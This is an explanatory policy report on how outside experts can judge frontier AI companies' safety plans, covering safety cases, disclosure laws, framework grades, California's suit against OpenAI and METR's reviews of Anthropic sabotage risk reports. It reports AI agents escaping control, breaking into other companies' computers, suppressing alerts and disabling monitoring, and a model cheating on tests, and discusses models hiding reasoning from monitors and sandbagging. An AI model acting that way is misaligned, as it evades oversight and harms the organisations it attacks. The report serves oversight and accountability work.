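- *The evidence, and why the tests are valid.* This includes the full design of each test, the pass mark and how the company chose it, and what it did to draw out the model's best performance or detect sandbagging. The company should then explain why success in the test predicts success in real use. Reviewers should also see records of typical runs, failures and near misses. Ideally, they would run tests of their own.
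- *The known defeaters.* The company should list every serious doubt it has not resolved and say which part of its argument it considers weakest. Reviewers should write their own list before they read the company's, so that it does not limit what they look for.
- *The remaining risk.* The company should estimate the risk that remains after all its precautions and explain why it is acceptable. A rough estimate is still useful if readers can see where it came from. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgment to estimate the harm from chemical, biological and similar weapons. It called the estimates highly uncertain, but an expert can at least dispute the scenarios behind them.
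- *The conditions that would void the plan.* These might include a new version of either model, a new tool, a higher score on a test of stealth or an incident that the older model missed. The company should also give an expiry date and explain how it would notice that one of the conditions had been met.

A company may have good reasons to withhold some of this from the public. The reviewers asked that it say what it is withholding and what part this plays in the argument, so that readers can see where the argument depends on something they have not read. They also wanted the organisation to be the named author of a safety case, because it takes responsibility for the decision and because people are uncomfortable criticising a named colleague's work.

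A plan for a system that nobody has built can't include test results, but it can include its main claim, its assumptions, any known doubts and what would make the organisation abandon it. An expert can then judge whether the argument would work if the assumptions held, and what research would be needed to test them.

Supplying the full list would be hard for a company that releases a new model every few months. The review covered only one round of comment on one risk, and the reviewers did not know whether a faster process was possible. A company could shorten a review by supplying the first three items before it starts, since the reviewers spent much of their effort reconstructing them.

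### Models that a company uses for its own research

Reviewers find it hardest to get this information about models used inside a company, because there may be no public version to examine. Charnock and colleagues set out what companies should disclose about these models. They include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as writing code for AI research, producing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use the same model. The important facts are how much freedom the company gives the model in its own laboratory and who checks its work.

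They divide the information into four categories and consider what each would cost the company.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and how well they do on tests of research skill | Reveals strategy to rivals, and the tests take effort to run |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and how long they work without human direction | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
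| Safeguards | How the company monitors its models, and how hard it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | May expose weaknesses |
| Governance | Which uses are banned, who has access, and how staff report problems | May show that internal rules are poor |

A company could reduce most of these drawbacks by publishing only a summary, and it could withhold some facts until after a model's release. Charnock and colleagues admit that some drawbacks would remain. A regulator who reads a confidential report may still find the company's practices alarming. A company might also excuse its own weak rules by pointing out that a rival has disclosed even weaker ones.

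If a company will not disclose everything, they would start with four items, which they consider valuable and fairly cheap:

- which worrying behaviour the company watches for, and what it plans to do if it finds any
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it applies to the internal models
- what proportion of changes to the process for training its most advanced models a human expert reviews, and how

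The last item is especially useful because outsiders can track the number over time. If the proportion fell from 90% to 20% in a year, the company would be relying far more on its AI systems to check each other, regardless of its written policy. The company should also describe the method, because the figure would not show how careful the remaining human reviews were.

Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company makes a significant change in how it uses its models. They prefer a separate report to an extra section in a system card, since a company may use a model internally for months without releasing anything. If little has changed, the company could largely confirm its previous report. They expect most of the expense to come at the start, when the company has to make an inventory of its internal models, but they do not estimate the amount. They recognise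 that companies may treat any such list as the most they need to disclose.

A complete report can still be wrong, and outsiders without access to the models cannot check whether the company has understated what the models can do or how freely they work. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written statement that proves false can be used against them, but this deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the truth.

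## How much can outsiders judge from what companies publish now?

The leading AI companies publish much more about safety than they did when OpenAI released its 2022 plan. An outside expert can usually tell from these documents what a company intends to do and which dangers worry it. It is harder to tell what the company has bound itself to do. Several companies have also weakened their promises to stop if the danger becomes too great.

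### Anthropic's policy, roadmap and risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Report. Until then, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, explains that Anthropic dropped this commitment because, if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

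The remaining promises vary in strength. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", though it will grade its progress publicly and try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. It also promises either to maintain the precautions described in a risk report or to report any noteworthy change, so it could relax its monitoring for a month and still keep that promise by disclosing the change later.

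Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" one and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions apply, and outsiders will usually have even less.

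Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. A year at double speed would bring two ninefold improvements, which multiply to 81-fold. The definition is unusually exact, but an outsider would need Anthropic's internal figures to apply it, and someone would still have to judge how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

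The same definition determines when Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed from outside. Review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders judge whether the model is highly capable. They share the judgment about the redactions with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers would see almost everything, and Anthropic would ask them to comment publicly on the reasoning and the redactions within 30 days. METR has already reviewed some of Anthropic's reports, but the policy allows Anthropic to publish many more without a review.

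In the public version, Anthropic must show where it has removed something and try to explain why, if only in general terms. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with its rivals, it must say that too. Outsiders can then distinguish an argument that a model is safe from an argument that someone else would have built it anyway.

### OpenAI's framework and safety cases

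OpenAI's main rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which sets two levels of dangerous capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model's capability as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The rules cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put several misalignment-related dangers, such as sandbagging and undermining safeguards, in a separate group for further research because it was still developing tests for them.

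In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In May, OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

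In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that a developer should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that an AI safety case could yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft.

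The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical guidelines that advise developers to check the training data for tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of the AI's actions, and track how often a model detects that it is being tested. Developers are also advised to hide the model's written reasoning from the programs that score its work, so that it does not learn to disguise that reasoning from the people monitoring it. The guidelines do not cover how a model is used after training, inside or outside the company.

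The procedure for approving a training run is stricter than anything in OpenAI's 2022 plan. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that a second team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody answers a serious alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. Elverlin had complained that the 2022 plan named nobody with the authority to stop, and these guidelines do name such people, although everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

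In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Outsiders can now discuss whether this procedure is sensible, but to judge whether OpenAI was right to approve a particular run, they would have to read its safety case. In Bu's account, internal oversight bodies receive the case and auditors get enough access to check it, while the public learns the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

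### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have published frameworks too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used internally. It is less clear who would act on a warning. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the company's response plan would go to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as one of several named councils. The institute could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

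Meta has published more detail than before on how it identifies risks and has added provisions for losing control of an AI. The institute wants Meta to add measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether it follows its own framework. The institute also found thresholds at xAI but no procedure connecting them to release decisions, so a reader who learned that a model had crossed a threshold would still not know what xAI would do next.

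### How graders have scored the documents

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has assessed the frameworks in the most detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company or critic can dispute any one of them.

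Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of what Stelling and colleagues were looking for already existed somewhere in the industry. The gap was widest for governance (who takes decisions and who checks them), where the combined best practices would earn 75%, against a median of 20%. For risk analysis, they would earn only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance rules from older industries, but that methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

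Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" to avoid committing themselves on the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators that include test results, the treatment of whistleblowers and military uses of AI. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in the two areas closest to a technical plan.

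| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, along with its research and internal controls. In the Summer 2025 edition, no company scored above D. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI received D+. (The institute's summary says that no company exceeds C-, but the highest grade it gave was D+.) The rise is a fraction of a grade in an average of a few experts' scores, and each expert chose their own weights, so it is very weak evidence that the plans had improved. The panel called the companies' efforts "entirely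 inadequate". One of its objections was that methods for reading a model's internal workings or its written reasoning might detect a problem without preventing it.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose, so a company that honestly described a reckless plan could score well. It awards up to 100 points for information about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use a model. In the third edition, published in December 2025, the average across 13 companies was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14.

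### What a grade measures

None of these scores shows whether a company's plan would work. Stelling and colleagues say that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a company may not do what it has written. A company that publishes a numerical limit on risk, names an officer to enforce it and promises an annual audit would gain marks for all three, even if the limit was far too high. Excellent safeguards that a company never described would earn it no marks.

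The Future of Life Institute's panel does judge the substance of the plans, especially on existential safety, but its grades also depend on other factors. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for safety frameworks although neither had published one. The institute explains that these ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Its indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. A company might have good reasons for declining to sign, and its refusal would not be evidence about its safeguards.

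SaferAI and the institute both ranked Anthropic first on safety frameworks, but SaferAI's 34% sounds like a clear failure and the institute's B- like a respectable pass. Part of the difference may come from timing, since Anthropic rewrote its policy between the two assessments. Much of it comes from SaferAI's choice to compare AI companies with industries that have had decades of practice. The agreement on first place is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both divide safety frameworks into the same four areas, and someone who rejected those categories would have reason to doubt both results.

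The record so far doesn't show whether companies with better grades have fewer accidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three best overall grades, and in 2026 AI systems from all three broke into other organisations' computers. But these companies also build some of the most capable models, and a company that investigates its own tests will find more to report.

The grades are most useful for finding gaps. Anyone can check whether a document provides for a risk officer or defines a threshold, and a company can correct either omission. Judging whether the correction made anyone safer requires other evidence.

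### Are vague commitments a reasonable first draft?

In 2012 Karnofsky found the Singularity Institute's arguments too vague to rebut. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he defended AI companies whose safety commitments were also vague, comparing the commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds faults.

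Karnofsky's argument starts from how hard it would be to do better. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk from a known set of accidents. To do the same for the danger that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, a company would need to know which kinds of people it could help, with which weapons, and by how much. Karnofsky pointed out that there were no past incidents to count and no such AI systems to study. Good evidence might become available only once the danger was present, and other industries had taken decades to develop mature methods. He did not think it realistic to halt AI development for that long, or wise to do nothing about the risks in the meantime.

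He therefore wanted companies to publish rough rules, try them out and revise them. He thought critics should complain less about a lack of rigour. They could instead ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists the important open questions and eventually resolves them.

Anthropic does very well on frequency. It issued seven new versions of its policy between Karnofsky's article and July 2026, and it keeps a public log of the changes. Some of the changes were the kind of improvement he had in mind. Readers of Version 3.0 noticed that the threshold for AI-driven research could refer to either the productivity of researchers or the overall pace of progress, and five weeks later Anthropic specified the overall pace. Later in April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

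The record on open questions is poorer. The policy's first version called for tests with enough safety margin to give warning before a model trained with six times the effective computing power became dangerous. After a year Anthropic reported that its techniques could not predict this with confidence, and it revised the policy to acknowledge the problem. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an important threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. By Version 3.4 it had stopped trying to specify in advance which tests would settle such questions. Karnofsky was right that they were hard, and two and a half years of revision had clarified the difficulty but not resolved it.

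His comparison with software is weakest for promises to halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies, found that all three had set conditions for halting development if their precautions were insufficient. By summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic's stated reason was competition, not a discovery that pausing was unnecessary.

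Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to change the policy, including if its competitors made no similar commitments. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it will be hard to keep when the time comes, and outsiders can't count on it if the company can revise it at that point. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the work on the new version. By his test of how often a company revises its framework, the change would count in Anthropic's favour, since the test does not distinguish a stronger rule from a weaker one.

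Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, and they recommend that companies log and explain their changes. Anthropic's log shows that it extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six after finishing one round late. Readers can judge whether Anthropic's reason, that the extra time would prevent rushed tests, is convincing.

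OpenAI extended its monitoring and cut its training systems off from the live internet after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It learned from experience, as Karnofsky hoped companies would, but another company suffered the consequences. A software company can release an imperfect product because most faults do limited damage before someone repairs them, but for the most severe AI risks there may be no chance to revise the rules afterwards.

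## What does the law require companies to disclose?

Until 2026, American AI companies that published a safety framework did so by choice. California now requires the largest developers to publish one, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. Outside experts can therefore count on having documents to review. Only the European rules clearly require a company to argue that its precautions are good enough, and the company makes that argument to a regulator.

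### California and the states that copied it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. A developer based elsewhere is covered if people in California can use its models. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

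A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions follow, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages models it uses internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish a justification for any important change within 30 days. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card.

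Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The public does not receive these summaries and cannot obtain them through a public records request.

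The revenue test leaves a gap. Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded, plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence. A company like that could train an extremely capable model without having to publish a framework, as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million. Smaller developers have to publish a report only when they release a model, and the report covers little more than the release date, languages and intended uses.

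A California Legislature analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the bill on the same subject that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics. The state office in charge must agree to any change in the reporting schedule and may add requirements for what companies report or publish.

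New York also dropped a record-keeping requirement from its RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep records of their tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them, which are the records an outside expert would most want. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, the governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended act in March 2026. The amended act replaced the earlier text and does not include the requirement.

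Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers the same ten topics as California's law and, from 2028, also requires a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require such an audit.

### What companies may remove

The three states have almost the same redaction clause. A company may remove whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the full text for five years.

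The company decides which redactions are necessary, and no official has to approve them before it publishes. Neither California nor New York gives outside reviewers a right to read the redacted passages.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

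The EU AI Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance another way.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company gives its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before releasing a model, it also prepares a Model Report, which must justify the company's decision that the risks are acceptable. The report must explain the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and include at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Barrett and colleagues lacked much of this information when they reviewed DeepMind's safety case.

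The AI Office receives both documents in full, except where national security law requires redactions. Signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Independent experts may therefore learn no more than they would under SB 53, although the Commission can appoint some to evaluate a model on its behalf.

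| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who owes the main documents | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
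| Main documents | Framework, and a report with each model | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit report | Framework and Model Report |
| Who sees them | The public; the state also gets summaries on internal use | Same | Same; an auditor sees the unredacted versions | The AI Office in full; the public sometimes gets a summary |
| Detail demanded | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" them | As in California | A justification for accepting the risk, with examples from tests |
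| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | For the AI Office, national security law only; for the public, safeguards and commercial secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

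A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

### How a company could comply without explaining itself

SB 53's tenth topic is the risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Consider again the company whose newest model writes its software while an older model watches for sabotage. Its framework might cover the topic like this:

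> An AI monitor reviews the code our models write. Staff investigate serious alerts. We assess the monitor regularly and strengthen it when necessary.

This describes how the company approaches the risk, and the company may do exactly what it has written. But an expert could not tell from it how much sabotage the monitor misses, what makes an alert serious, or why the company believes a weaker model can catch a stronger one. The company would not have to redact anything, because it would never have written its reasoning down.

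When the company released the model, it would have to add a summary of its risk assessment. It might write that it had tested the monitor on simulated sabotage and found the results satisfactory. An expert would need to see the test, the pass mark and the failures to dispute that, but the law requires only a summary. Neither statute sets a minimum level of detail, though a court might decide that such a thin account does not describe the company's approach, and the words "in detail" in New York's statute would make that easier to argue.

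The penalties may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks. All three states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A company that promised its monitor would catch 98% of sabotage attempts could be fined if the figure fell to 95%, but it would be very hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to strengthen the monitor "when necessary". Stelling and colleagues had found such wording in many company frameworks before these laws took effect.

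The laws still help reviewers in some ways. A company can no longer quietly drop a commitment, because it must publish the new version and justify the change. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California also forbids companies from punishing or silencing safety staff who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger. An employee might then reveal that the monitor hardly works, which no outsider could have learned from the framework.

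### What an auditor would add

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works as intended. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

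The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied", any important failures and the quality of its internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask to see the report, but the company may redact their copy too, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full report.

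Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review. In the example, the auditor would check that a monitor exists, that staff investigate serious alerts and that someone assesses the monitor regularly. The company could pass even if the monitor missed half of all sabotage, because its framework doesn't commit it to catching more. A good auditor would probably notice the problem and might mention it when describing the company's controls, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the precautions are adequate.

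Two California measures of 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, began as bills in 2025 and concern auditors themselves. AB 1405 originally required AI auditors to enrol in a public register run by a state agency, and gave people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. SB 813 originally let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injury or property damage. A register would help companies and regulators find auditors and learn of complaints, but it would not give auditors access to a company's evidence. Certification could reveal more if the certifying body demanded that evidence, but a developer seeking legal protection would have a reason to choose a body that demanded little.

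### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. At the end of September, his office announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information, to OpenAI (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general also joined a coalition of states demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

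California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened.

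He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with already public material, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, after telling his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

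In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He described OpenAI's response to the attack as "extensive and transparent", citing its detailed technical reports, the independent reports and its stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

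OpenAI published a lot about the Hugging Face attack, but that does not answer the complaint about the other incidents, because an expert would need the records of all the incidents to determine whether they had a common cause. Bonta's account of what OpenAI withheld is only one side's allegation.

Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. He cites its October report that agents used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. Companies may conclude that candour is legally dangerous. If they respond by publishing less, outside experts will lose some of the most useful evidence they have.

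The suit makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which means endangering a community or a large number of people. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. When the state filed the case, New York and Illinois could not yet enforce their own laws, and the European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August.

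SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but many losses of control would not qualify. An incident counts if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe. It can also count if a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody, the incident could easily meet none of these conditions.

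## What do reviewers learn from the unpublished version?

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will read companies' unredacted safety documents. METR has been reading some of Anthropic's since August 2025, and it has learned less from the passages Anthropic had removed than from the answers to its own questions. It has reviewed a pilot "sabotage risk report" on the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, a second on Claude Opus 4.6, and the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development (R&D). METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion each time, but it found several of the arguments weak and, in the R&D section, the evidence inadequate.

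Sabotage here means a misaligned AI acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The pilot report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing safety research badly or tampering with the training data of its successors. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, mainly because it believed Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

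### METR's questions about the pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the unpublished material that Anthropic supplied. This material included the full text of the report, a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

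METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of things it would otherwise have had to assume. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would conceal a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had never seen the model do badly on a test on purpose. Several items concerned the model's written reasoning, which helps people monitor the model only if it reflects what the model is actually doing. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

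After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate
- a "deceptive AI" character that early versions of the model had sometimes adopted, and what Anthropic had done about it
- how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, after allowing for better training methods
- how far training might have taught the model to alter its written reasoning
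- whether any employee had reported wrongdoing connected with the report

Anthropic first said that its training put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report. METR attributed the original answer to miscommunication inside the company. The error mattered because Anthropic's argument relied on monitoring that reasoning.

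METR could check few of the answers itself. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses, and Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

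### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic argued in the pilot report that a model with a hidden motive would need to reason about it in writing, where somebody would probably notice. METR thought this was true of complicated plans but not necessarily of simple ones, because training might give a model a misaligned habit that it followed by something like instinct. For the same reason, METR thought Anthropic was too confident that recognising tests had not made Opus 4 behave better in them. METR still considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models.

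METR also found that Anthropic had not explained how difficult some kinds of sabotage would be. Anthropic had said that tampering with safety research or training data would take complex actions, but the difficulty depends on a company's precautions. METR thought existing models might be capable of such sabotage if a company took no precautions. A smaller complaint was that Anthropic had counted Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as evidence that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought the two were barely related.

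These criticisms became more serious with Opus 4.6, because Anthropic could rely less on the model being incapable. For that review, METR received the full report and another draft from the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and it asked more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it said it was "uncertain" about one of the four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

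METR's first main objection was that the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial. Anthropic had not studied closely enough how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, none of it very severe, and concluded that there might be more. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in five. The comparison is rough because METR ran the models on different infrastructure and checked them for cheating in slightly different ways.

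The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. METR wanted Anthropic to state which long tasks were beyond the model, so that someone could test the prediction.

Some of Anthropic's private answers eased METR's doubts. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had looked at those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then reduced its objection from "significant" to "minor".

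Another answer concerned a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that the model was much better at this than earlier models, but told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained mistakes.

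METR admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding whether to release it. A reviewer judging the model before release would have had only the arguments that METR found weak.

### A survey of sixteen employees

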